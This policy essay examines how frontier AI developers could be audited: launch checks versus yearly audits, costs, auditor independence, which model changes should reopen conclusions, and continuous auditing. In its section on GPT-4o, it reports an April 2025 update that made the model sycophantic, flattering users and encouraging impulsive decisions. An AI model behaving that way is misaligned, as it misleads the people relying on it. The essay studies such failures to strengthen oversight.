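The argument that launch dates would rush auditors is convincing for long, open-ended work, such as a full assessment of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which might take a good assessor months. It is much less convincing for a brief check that the required tests took place, because the records should already exist, and a developer that can't produce them in time should probably delay the launch.

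### What it would cost, and who would do it

OpenAI and Anthropic each released six top models between February and mid-November 2026. An AAL-1 engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000, so six would cost a developer $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year, compared with $1 million or more for one AAL-2 engagement. An AAL-1 engagement for each of Anthropic's twelve launches in those months would have cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million.

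Six AAL-1 audits would cost more than one AAL-2 audit, but they wouldn't tell people more about the company. Each AAL-1 auditor could take the developer's documents at face value and miss the same gap between what staff write down and what they do, while an AAL-2 auditor would have months to look for it.

None of these sums is large for a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits only of companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Even for a company that had spent just $1 billion, three years of AAL-1 tests at $3.6 million a year would come to about 1% of that spending.

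Time is a bigger obstacle. An AAL-2 engagement takes months, and a top model stays at the top for only about two months. If a developer commissioned a three-month AAL-2 audit of each of its six top models in a year, it would need 18 months of auditing every year. At least one audit would always be running, often two, and many would end after the next model had come out.

There may also be too few people to do the audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized safety evaluators employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. AISI has over 100 technical staff, METR has roughly 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could probably cover the whole industry at the lower assurance levels, but not if every developer asked for the highest level.

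A rough calculation supports this, though the staffing figures are invented. If five developers each release six top models a year, and each test takes eight people three weeks, the total is 30 × 24 = 720 person-weeks. Sixteen people working 45 weeks a year could cover that if the releases were spread out. But in November 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all launched flagship models within ten days. Testing all three at once would have taken 24 people, and each team would have wanted its own specialists in biology and hacking. A yearly audit of the company avoids this problem because it can start whenever the auditors are free.

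But company audits need a wider range of skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team has to match the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role it lacks. By this standard, a team of eight is far too small for a frontier developer. Chiodo's standard is probably stricter than a check on a release gate requires, but an auditor would still need people who understand how models behave as well as people who understand controls.

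Both approaches can also weaken the auditor's independence. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they assess. Testers may lose access to the next model if they publish harsh findings. A company auditor who spends months at a developer's offices may become friends with the staff, which is why Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding evaluators inside developers is likely to lead to "cultural capture".

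Other professions often limit a single client to 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%, and only four companies took part in METR's exercise. Accounting firms have many other clients, so they could meet the limit easily and hire specialists for the technical work. METR avoids the problem by refusing payment for its assessments, although developers give it free access to their models.

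### When the framework changes during the year

An audit opinion covering a whole year is easy to interpret if the company's commitments stay the same throughout, but Anthropic's changed in 2026. Its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, took effect on February 24. The rewrite dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. After releasing Opus 4.7 in April, it made two more updates to the policy, which it called minor.

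An auditor of calendar year 2026 would therefore have to work with at least four versions. The old version applied for the first 54 days, when Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Later versions applied for the other 311 days and the other ten launches in the release table.

Suppose the auditor writes that Anthropic "complied with its Responsible Scaling Policy throughout 2026". That could be true, but a reader who remembered the old pledge might think Anthropic had kept it all year, and a reader comparing the opinion with one for 2025 might conclude that nothing had changed.

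The problem is worse if the company breaks a promise before withdrawing it. Another developer might discover in January that its safeguards are inadequate, keep training despite a pledge to pause, and delete the pledge in late February. The auditor then has to decide whether the January breach of its framework is material, even though the same conduct would not be a breach in March. It probably is material, because customers were entitled to rely on the pledge in January and the developer may have deleted it to avoid being found in breach.

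New duties also complicate audits. Version 3.0 relies on regular Risk Reports, so an auditor would need to test for documents that the earlier version hadn't required in the same form. On May 8, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that covers automated research and development.

An auditor could make such an opinion readable by giving a separate conclusion for each version and listing every commitment the company removed or weakened, with the date. It would also help to have some criteria the company can't rewrite, such as the Illinois duty to publish and justify material changes to a framework. But the Illinois law doesn't say when a developer must pause, so the company can still relax its commitment to pause without breaching anything.

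An opinion about a single launch avoids most of this trouble, because the auditor would have only one version of the policy to apply. Opus 4.6, for example, came out under the old policy and Opus 4.8 under a later one.

### A yearly opinion and a check at each launch

The two approaches can share the work. Once a year, an auditor would give an opinion on the release gate as a whole, covering the entire period. At each launch, the same auditor or another would carry out a short check that is identical every time. It might ask:

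- whether the model in the test records is the one going on sale, with the same filters and tools
- whether every test in the framework finished before the executive in charge approved the launch
- whether the model scored so high on any dangerous-capability test that the test has stopped being informative
- whether outside testers had the time and access the developer had promised them, and what it did about their findings
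- which version of the framework applied
- when staff first started using the model.

Every answer is a date, a document or a yes or no, so two competent auditors should nearly always agree. Management could sign an assertion that the model had passed each step, and the auditor could examine that assertion under the ordinary attestation rules. If the developer kept decent records, two people could probably finish the examination in a few days. They wouldn't judge whether the model was safe, so the developer would have much less to rush or argue over.

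The developer's internal auditors could prepare the file. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers how such a team might cover controls on models, the systems around them and governance. Brundage and colleagues don't think internal auditors are independent enough to give credible assurance alone, so an outside auditor would still have to sign.

The yearly audit would cover what the launch check can't. The auditor would compare the deployment log with the list of checks to see whether any model had launched without one. They would interview staff about pressure to sign off, examine security, and look at unreleased models. They would also ask whether staff had kept the records behind the launch checks honestly, since checking documents is worthless if people fill them in afterwards. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest examining things that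 change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year and reviewing releases as they happen.

The combination would help most with the two weaknesses of a yearly opinion, which are that it samples few releases and doesn't cover new models. A customer on launch day would know that this model had gone through the gate, instead of guessing from six earlier ones. But the customer would learn little about whether the tests were any good. In the invented example earlier, the quality of the tests mattered more than certainty about the gate.

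This is the reason for the question about uninformative tests. If a model was too capable for a test to be informative, the auditor could call for a full AAL-1 test of that model. A small, cheap model with unremarkable scores would need only the short check before release. If the full test took longer than the launch schedule allowed, the developer could delay the launch or restrict the model to vetted users until the test was finished.

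If each short check cost $25,000 (an invented figure), twelve would cost $300,000 a year. One AAL-2 audit would add about $1 million, and full AAL-1 tests of two models would add $600,000 to $1.2 million. The total, $1.9 million to $2.5 million, is within the range for testing all six top models at AAL-1 and would also pay for an opinion on the company.

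## Which changes to a model should reopen an audit conclusion?

A change should reopen an audit conclusion when it could make that conclusion wrong, whether or not the model gets a new name. The US laws and bills mostly let the developer judge this first. The EU's Code of Practice is more specific and lists further training, new tools and extra computing time as possible reasons to redo an assessment. Regulators of medical devices, cloud services and aircraft have sorted changes for years, but they can usually predict a change's effects from the design. With an AI model, someone often has to test the changed version to find out.

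### What can change under the same name

| Change | Example | Conclusion it could undermine |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The developer retrains the model on customers' ratings of its answers | How the model behaves, including what it refuses |
| Safety classifiers (filters that block harmful requests or answers) | The developer makes a filter less sensitive after complaints | How hard it is to get dangerous help |
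| System prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) | A new line tells the model to be less cautious | How the model behaves in ordinary use |
| Tools | The model can now run programs on a remote computer | How much damage it could do |
| Context handling (what the model retains during a long task) | New software condenses earlier work so that the model can keep going | How long and complex a task it can finish |
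| Access | The developer opens a restricted model to everyone | How likely misuse is |

Brundage and colleagues also include changes in how several copies of a model work together and adjustments that make a model cheaper to run. They report that developers often make changes without giving outside testers early access, or tell the testers only after customers have the new version.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

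OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. Over the next year it released five major updates under the same name, about one every ten weeks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each involved new post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text.

OpenAI's update to GPT‑4o on April 24 and 25, 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together caused the sycophancy. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

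Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. The company didn't proactively announce the update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, then on Monday began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In six days, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again.

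An auditor who relied on announcements wouldn't have known there was anything to review, and rerunning OpenAI's own tests would have revealed nothing wrong. A rule that reopens a conclusion only when test scores change would therefore have failed here. Reopening it whenever the developer changes the weights would have worked, provided that the auditor then looked beyond the existing tests. OpenAI concluded that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates.

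### One model with two scores

On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that presents the puzzles to a model and carries out its moves, and 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features that OpenAI designed.

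Switching to the second harness, the software around the model, raised Astra's score by 37.2 percentage points. That is more than the 32.5-point gap on the standard harness between Astra and Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Solving puzzles isn't dangerous, and the same features might add much less on a hacking test. But an auditor who tested a model's hacking skills with a basic harness couldn't assume the result still held once customers got better context handling. Auditors should test with the most powerful setup customers can get, and test again when the developer offers a more powerful one. The EU Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), comes close to requiring this. Developers who sign it have to make their tests match the tools and surrounding software they expect people to use with the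 model, and the techniques that people trying to misuse it could apply.

### What counts as a substantial modification?

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a catastrophic risk assessment necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing the weights and adding a feature. The Commerce Department would have 180 days from enactment to write more detailed criteria, and each large developer would have to explain in its framework how it applies them.

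This definition is somewhat circular. A developer that believes a change is harmless has no reason to assess it, and without an assessment the developer is unlikely to discover that it was wrong. The bill's daily fines would also apply to a developer that wrongly skipped a transparency report, but only if someone noticed the omission.

It is also unclear whether retraining counts. The definition covers changes in deployment, and none of its examples involves the developer itself changing the weights. But elsewhere the bill refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which suggests that further training does count. The Commerce Department's criteria would have to settle this. The bill is clearer that an emergency order to suspend a model would also apply to any model made by modifying its weights, unless the order said otherwise, so a developer couldn't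 escape the order by retraining the model and renaming it.

Under the Illinois law, the developer's own framework contains the method for deciding which changes count. An auditor could check whether the developer had followed that method, but a developer with a lax method might pass easily.

The EU's AI Act applies a "substantial modification" test to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not to general-purpose models as such. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system goes on the market, that the provider hadn't planned for in its original assessment. The change must also affect whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. Providers can therefore keep a change out of this category by planning for it in the original assessment.

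For those models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address the different problem of when a company that modifies another company's model takes on legal duties of its own. It does so if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also gives fixed thresholds, including a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its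 enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

A threshold like this is easy to apply because it measures how much work went into a change, but it is a poor guide to the change's effect. A new tool or a weaker filter can have a large effect without any further training.

The EU Code instead focuses on the effects of a change. Developers have to explain in each Model Report why a model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The Code's examples of reasons to update the report include further post-training, additional tools, more computing time for each answer, new uses, serious incidents and better test methods. If the developer itself plans to release the change, it must finish a full risk assessment before customers get the new version.

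### The EU rule for similar models

The Code lets developers do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The reference model must either have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The developer must also know it well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The newer model then has to meet three conditions:

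- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the newer model could cause harm.
- Its scores on relevant quick benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, apart from negligible error and minor gains that don't materially increase risk.
- Nothing else that the developer knows about the model, including its tools and safeguards, is likely to increase risk materially.

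A model that qualifies for every risk doesn't need outside evaluators, updates every six months or a published summary of its Model Report. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and gives the example of a developer that trains Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the developer can show that Opus is safe, it might rely on that work for the smaller models when they have similar safeguards.

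The developer compares models separately for each risk, not by overall ability. Claude Opus 4.8 was weaker overall than Mythos Preview but beat it on two weapons-related tests. It would have had trouble qualifying for weapons risk unless Anthropic could show that the gains were minor, but it might have qualified for other risks.

The rule also seems to prevent long chains of comparisons. Suppose model B qualifies because it resembles A, and C resembles B. If B skipped part of the full assessment, it apparently can't be the reference for C, so the developer has to compare C with A. Without this limit, a developer could make ten small changes in a row and end up with a model very different from any it had fully assessed.

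One weakness is the grace period. If a reference model turns out to be less safe than the developer thought, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. At the 2026 release pace, it would release about three more top models in that time.

### One update under each test

Suppose a developer releases a model in March and updates it in June. The weights and name stay the same, but the model can now run programs on remote computers. The developer also relaxes the filter for hacking requests because security professionals complained that it blocked their normal work. The table applies each test to this update and to a retraining like the one that changed GPT-4o.

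| Test | New tool and relaxed filter | Retraining like GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Probably counts, since a new feature is one of the bill's examples | Probably doesn't count, since sycophancy is hard to link to a catastrophe |
| Illinois law | Depends on the developer's own method | Depends on the developer's own method |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Counts only if the model is part of such a system and the change was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | Same |
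| European Commission's computing threshold | Below the threshold, because there is no training | Very probably below the threshold, which is in any case meant for other companies' modifications |
| EU Code, Model Report update | Counts if it seriously weakens the case that the cyber risk is acceptable | Might count, because changes in a model's tendencies can be grounds for an update |
| EU Code, similarly safe model | Probably fails for cyber risk but might pass for biological risk | Depends on whether the developer knows about the new behavior |

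Benchmark scores can't be the only test of whether to reopen an audit conclusion. If a developer weakens a model's filter and gives the model a new tool, the weights stay the same, so the model would get the same score on any test run without the filter or the tool. But an attacker could get help more easily and do more with it.

The GPT-4o column shows the limits of laws about catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so an update could harm many users in smaller ways without requiring a new report.

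### Medical devices: agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI medical devices get approval for future changes before making them. Congress gave the agency this power in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. Take software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans:

1. The manufacturer applies to sell the software and includes a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining on images from new scanners. It also sets out how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, and assesses the benefits and risks.
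2. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
3. When the manufacturer retrains the software, it runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application.
4. If the new version fails, or the change wasn't in the plan, the ordinary rules apply. The manufacturer has to decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and file a new application if so.

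The manufacturer therefore classifies each change, within limits the FDA has already approved. If it misclassifies a change and sells a significantly changed device without authorization, the device is legally adulterated and misbranded. The FDA can send a warning letter, press for a recall or go to court to have the devices seized.

A plan that sets conditions for future changes could work well for adjustments to an AI developer's safeguards. For example, it might let the developer retune a filter whenever it likes, as long as the filter still blocks 98% of a secret set of 5,000 harmful requests (invented figures). The auditor would examine the plan once and then check the test records.

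A plan written in advance would work less well for further training. The stroke software does one task, so the manufacturer knows what to measure. A general-purpose model can gain an ability that nobody thought to include in the plan. The GPT-4o update would probably have passed the tests in any plan OpenAI wrote in early 2025, because OpenAI wasn't testing for sycophancy.

### Cloud services: telling customers about changes

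FedRAMP, the program that vets cloud services for US federal agencies, deals with products that change every day. Traditionally, a provider that wanted to make a significant change described how it would affect security and asked the responsible agency official to approve it. An independent assessor then tested the change.

FedRAMP published notification rules in 2025 that replace much of this advance approval. They work as follows:

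1. The provider sorts the change into a category. *Routine recurring* changes include ordinary patches, *adaptive* changes are moderate adjustments to the existing service, and *transformative* changes alter its risks in a major way.
2. For a routine change, the provider doesn't have to notify anyone.
3. For an adaptive change, it notifies its government customers within ten business days after finishing.
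4. For a transformative change, it shares its initial plans at least 30 business days before starting, followed by final plans and the results.
5. If the change moves the service into a different security category, such as from moderate to high impact, the provider needs a new assessment.

The provider classifies each change itself and must record its reasons. If it handles changes badly, FedRAMP can put it under a corrective action plan that requires it to wait longer or get approval in advance. In a serious case, the provider could lose its authorization. Corrective action plans of this kind seem well suited to AI developers, since a company that repeatedly called large changes small would lose the right to decide for itself.

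The notice period of 30 business days would be harder to copy, because it lasts six weeks and OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol only 26 days after GPT-6 Astra. If Sol had counted as a transformative change, OpenAI would have had to share its plans for Sol before Astra went on sale. It could share them confidentially with an auditor, but it would probably object to telling customers.

Changes to AI models are also harder to sort in advance. A cloud engineer can usually tell from the design that replacing the login system is a major change. An AI developer may have to finish training and testing a model before knowing which category the change belongs in, and by then the deadline for giving notice may have passed.

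### Aircraft: assuming that a change is major

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies a change to a certified aircraft design as minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect whether the aircraft is safe to fly. Every other change is major.

1. The manufacturer proposes a classification.
2. If the change is minor, the manufacturer can approve it using a method that the FAA has already accepted, without first sending in its data.
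3. If the change is major, the manufacturer has to show that the modified design meets the safety rules. The FAA, or people it has authorized to act for it, must approve the change.
4. If a major change is significant for the aircraft as a whole, the parts it affects generally have to meet the latest rules, instead of those that applied to the original design.
5. If the change is so extensive that the whole design needs re-examination, the manufacturer must apply for a new certificate.

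The 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer underestimates a change. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down by moving part of the tail. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and increased the most it could move the tail part at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. According to a 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee, Boeing didn't classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought more scrutiny from the FAA. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

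The assumption that a change is major would carry over well to AI, because the developer would have to justify leaving an old conclusion in place. The rest of the aviation approach carries over less easily. Engineers can calculate how a heavier door affects an aircraft's balance before anyone builds it, but nobody can yet calculate from a training plan whether a model will become better at hacking. Launches are also much further apart in aviation than in AI, so an aviation regulator can spend months on a major change.

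### No agreed trigger yet

Brundage and colleagues found no consensus in January 2026 on what should trigger a new certification, such as how large a gain in capability should count. Financial auditors have established thresholds for materiality. Brundage and colleagues' proposal that findings lapse when a key assumption fails would need a similar agreed threshold for AI. They also want developers to warn auditors of upcoming changes. They cite the EU rule on similar models as a precedent, and expect the field will eventually need an equivalent for products that do more computing with an unchanged model.

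The FRONTIER Act, introduced six months later, would leave the criteria to the Commerce Department, which might find it hard to choose a numerical threshold. Suppose a model answers half of all questions about dangerous biology correctly, and a tester gives each new version a fresh set of 200 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 5 points. The next table shows how often different thresholds would lead to the wrong decision.

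| Questions per test | Reopen if the score rises by | False alarm when nothing has changed | Chance of missing a real 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 points | 34% | 27% |
| 200 | 10 points | 2% | 84% |
| 2,000 | 3.2 points | 2% | 13% |

A short test would force auditors to choose between many false alarms and many missed gains. A longer test would reduce both, but writing 2,000 good questions about biological weapons for every update would be difficult and expensive. Each update should also be compared with the last version the auditor examined. If four updates each added 4 points, none would reach a 10-point threshold alone, but the model would have gained 16 points.

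Scores therefore work best alongside a simpler rule. As in aviation, an auditor could treat a conclusion as reopened by default when the developer changes the weights, loosens a safeguard, adds a tool, improves context handling or gives more people access. The developer could quickly close it again by showing that the change fell within a plan the auditor had already approved, or that the conclusion didn't depend on it. The auditor would also check a sample of the changes the developer had called minor, and a developer that repeatedly misclassified changes would have to ask the auditor first.

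An auditor can reopen one conclusion without repeating the whole audit. After the hypothetical June update, the auditor could rerun the hacking tests with the new tool and try to get past the relaxed filter. The conclusions about whistleblowers, the board and the security of the weights could stay as they were.

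## How would continuous auditing of a frontier developer work?

In continuous auditing, software tests a company's records as they come in and sends anything that breaks a rule to the auditor. At a frontier developer, the software could check within minutes whether the model running on the servers is the one an executive approved, but not whether the executive was right to approve it. Someone also has to examine the software before anyone relies on it, and again after major changes to the models, so a continuous audit still includes a good deal of slow human work.

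### Where the method comes from

Accounting researchers began to work on continuous auditing in the late 1980s, as large companies moved their records into databases. In 1989, Groomer and Murthy proposed the *embedded audit module*, a piece of code inside a company's database that captures the data the auditor wants to see. For example, the module might copy every payment over $10,000 that the same employee both requested and approved. The auditor would get the list that day, instead of perhaps finding one such payment in a sample a year later.

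AT&T's Bell Laboratories described its own system the same year, in *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989). *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper 2018, first published in 1991) explains that it was for AT&T's internal auditors, who had to audit large real-time systems that left no paper trail. The software displayed key figures from those systems together on the auditor's screen. In the first phase, it only took measurements and disturbed the systems little. In the second, it would have to intrude on them, but the auditors could test far more. An auditor at an AI developer would face the same choice between reading the developer's reports and connecting to its servers.

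Continuous checks on AI are still uncommon, even in finance. Australia's financial regulator reviewed how a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees used AI, and found that few had continuous validation or monitoring (quoted in Brown, 2026, *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*). Many of their internal audit teams also lacked the skills to assess AI.

### One claim, step by step

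Suppose a developer claims that it never deploys a model that hasn't passed its release gate. A continuous audit of that claim might work like this:

1. The auditor and the developer turn the claim into a rule that a computer can test. For every deployment, there must be an earlier approval, signed by an authorized executive, for the same model with the same settings. Every test in the framework must have finished before the approval. They also have to agree on whether "deployment" includes use by staff.
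2. The developer's servers create a record each time they load a model. It contains the time, the settings and a *hash*, a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. The approval system records the hash of the model the executive approved. Both systems sign their records cryptographically and send copies to the auditor at once, so nobody can quietly rewrite them later.
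3. Software looks for an approval that matches each deployment.
4. If it can't find one, it sends the auditor an exception.
5. The auditor investigates.
6. The auditor updates the opinion if necessary.

The invented records below cover one month. Real hashes are much longer.

| Deployed | Hash | Approval on file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 3, 10:00 | 7f3a | June 2, for 7f3a | Match |
| June 10, 09:00 | 91bc | None for 91bc | Exception |
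| June 18, 09:00 | c04e | June 18, 14:00, for c04e | Exception |
| June 25, 23:00 | 2d5e | None in the past 90 days | Exception |

The auditor asks about June 10 and learns that engineers had compressed the June 2 model to make it cheaper to run, which changed the hash. The compressed version needed its own approval if compression counts as a significant change under the framework, but the framework might not define which changes are significant.

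The executive says that on June 18 she approved the launch by phone at 8 a.m. and signed the form after lunch. Unless there is a message or some other trace of the call, the auditor should probably treat this as a breach.

The June 25 exception is a false alarm. During an outage, engineers restored an old version that the executive had approved in January, but the software searched only the last 90 days. The auditor has to correct the rule.

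The software found all three exceptions in minutes, but the auditor had to talk to people to understand any of them. The last step also needs a person, because software can change a status on a web page from "in force" to "under review", but someone has to decide how serious the June 18 breach was. The auditor might therefore maintain a live status all year and use the same records to sign a period opinion every quarter or year.

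Continuous auditing has the greatest advantage over an ordinary audit when there are many records. If a developer makes 300 deployments a year, counting every change of settings, and three of them lack approval, an auditor who checks 25 at random has a 77% chance of missing all three. Software that checks all 300 will catch all three, provided the servers recorded them.

### What software can and can't check

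| Claim | What software can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The servers are running the approved model | Whether the hashes match | Whether the servers report the right hash |
| An executive approved the launch in time | Signatures and times | Whether she read the test results |
| Only authorized staff can reach the weights | The access log against the list of names | Whether the list is too long |
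| The filters still block dangerous requests | The share of a fixed set of requests that they block each day | Whether real attackers would try something else |
| Staff can raise concerns without being punished | Very little | Whether people are afraid to speak |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Nothing useful | Almost everything |

A number alone would not be enough to assess the last two rows. For example, a developer could count the safety concerns that staff report each month. But if the count fell to zero, either staff have no concerns or they have stopped trusting the people who read the reports. An auditor would have to interview them to find out which.

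Repeated behavior tests are useful, but only for behavior that someone has thought to test. A daily test for flattery would probably have caught the GPT-4o update of April 2025 on its first day, but OpenAI had no such test.

### Three frequencies

Brundage and colleagues would audit the things that change quickly more often than those that change slowly. The questions in the table apply their three frequencies to the release gate.

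| Frequency | Subjects | Question about the release gate |
|---|---|---|
| Once or twice a year | Governance, safety culture, security, incident response, the design of the release gate | Can the executive in charge really stop a launch? |
| After an event | Training runs, releases, further training, incidents | Did this model go through every test? |
| Continuously | Settings, behavior, patterns of use | Are the servers still running the approved model with the approved filters? |

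They would also consider how much a change could affect the risk and how much assurance the readers need. One lead auditor would combine the results, because the significance of one piece of evidence can depend on the rest. A late signature is less worrying if interviews suggest that the executive is careful but disorganized, and more worrying if two engineers have already complained of pressure to launch.

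*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* compares three types of audit work. It rates conclusions about a model's behavior as going out of date fastest, followed by conclusions about the systems around the model, and then conclusions about governance. Frequent checks would therefore be most useful for models, but the paper also rates work on models as the most expensive and the most disruptive to launches.

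### Certificates that downgrade themselves

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should lapse when their assumptions fail, through what they call "live certification". Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers get access, and define which changes are material. A material change would automatically flag or downgrade the certificate until an auditor had reviewed it. A simpler version would give each certificate an expiry date.

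For example, a certificate might state that a model's safeguards against hacking are adequate as long as its hash stays the same, its filter is at least as strict as before, and it can't run programs on remote computers. Suppose the developer relaxes the filter on Tuesday after customers complain. The software detects the new setting and changes the certificate from "in force" to "under review". The auditor spends Wednesday and Thursday attacking the relaxed filter, then either restores the certificate with a new condition or withdraws it.

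A customer could see the change on Tuesday, whereas a finding withdrawn under the FRONTIER Act could stay on the developer's website for months.

Software should probably be able to downgrade a certificate but not restore it. A mistaken downgrade would waste some of the developer's time and cause some embarrassment, but a mistaken restoration could lead customers to rely on safeguards that no longer work.

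The main practical difficulty is that the certificate might be under review too much of the time. If a developer makes one relevant change a week and each review takes two days, the certificate will be under review 29% of the time, and customers may learn to ignore the "under review" warning. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should avoid overreacting to changes. It would help if the developer and auditor agreed on some changes in advance, as medical device makers do with the FDA.

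The idea has precedents. Brundage and colleagues point out that organizations with information-security certificates have to maintain their controls continuously, and that an aviation company has to seek an amendment to its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. They also imagine an oversight body running a public tracker that lists each AI company's policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions.

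METR has done something like this by hand. It reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, and published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make (METR, 2026). It promised another update if the final changes materially affected its opinions. Readers could tell which version of the report each opinion was about, but only because the reviewers were paying attention.

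### A European specification

ETSI (2026), one of the European Union's three official standards organizations, announced a specification for *continuous auditing-based conformity assessment* (CABCA) on January 27. The specification should help companies meet the EU AI Act's rules on monitoring high-risk AI systems after they go on sale, though the Act doesn't require anyone to use it. ETSI expects future European standards to require continuous assessment.

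ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) gives the example of a fictional company whose AI assistant summarizes customer-support messages and might leak personal data. The company first lists the rules that apply, including EU privacy law. It then translates them into measurements, such as the number of email addresses in every 1,000 summaries. Each measurement needs a threshold, a justification for the threshold and a stated frequency. The people who will rely on the results then review and approve the plan.

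The continuous part begins only after this approval. Software gathers evidence, compares it with the thresholds and reports whether the system complies fully, partly or not at all. The next round of measurements shows whether any corrective action has worked. A cycle can start on a schedule or after an event such as a drop in performance or a security problem. One also starts whenever the company deploys a new model, so the method would keep up with releases, which an annual audit can't do.

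The company can judge the results itself, give them to an independent assessor or use them to obtain a certificate. In the most automated version, the certifier's software reads the evidence as it arrives and maintains a "living certificate", which it can renew or revoke. The company is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certifier is liable for applying the rules correctly and impartially.

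A company can also build a supplier's results into its own assessment. A hospital software firm that uses a frontier model could automatically check the model developer's compliance status. If the developer lost that status, the firm's own status might change the same day. Customers would learn of problems quickly, but a false alarm at one developer could disrupt hundreds of them.

CABCA works better for checking whether an assistant leaks email addresses than for auditing a frontier developer. It applies to one AI system at a time and covers only requirements that can be measured. ETSI assumes that requirements can be made measurable for any type of AI system. Leaked email addresses are easy to count, but there is no agreed way to measure whether the risk of a biological attack is acceptable. A developer that followed CABCA could get daily results on many easily measured requirements but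 none on whether that risk is acceptable, which is the most important question.

The company under audit also does most of the work. It defines the scope, leads the work of turning that scope into measurements, and builds and runs the system. An outside assessor has to "verify or formally accept" these choices. Verifying them would take serious work, but the assessor could instead formally accept them, which might involve very little.

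Shea Brown's main argument is that CABCA still depends on point-in-time work. Before the automatic checks can start, the company must show that it has the necessary expertise, monitoring equipment and risk management, and someone must approve the plan. ETSI's text supports him, since it requires a new approval whenever the company makes significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements. Brown runs BABL AI, which sells independent audits, so he has an interest in showing that companies still need them. His argument is still sound, because software that measures compliance can be wrong, and running it more often doesn't correct the error.

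Brown expects the initial examination to take weeks and to be needed much less often than the automatic checks. That is plausible for a bank's credit model, but at a frontier developer that releases a top model every two months, each release could count as a significant change. If each approval took three weeks, the developer would need 18 weeks of point-in-time work a year to support its continuous audit.

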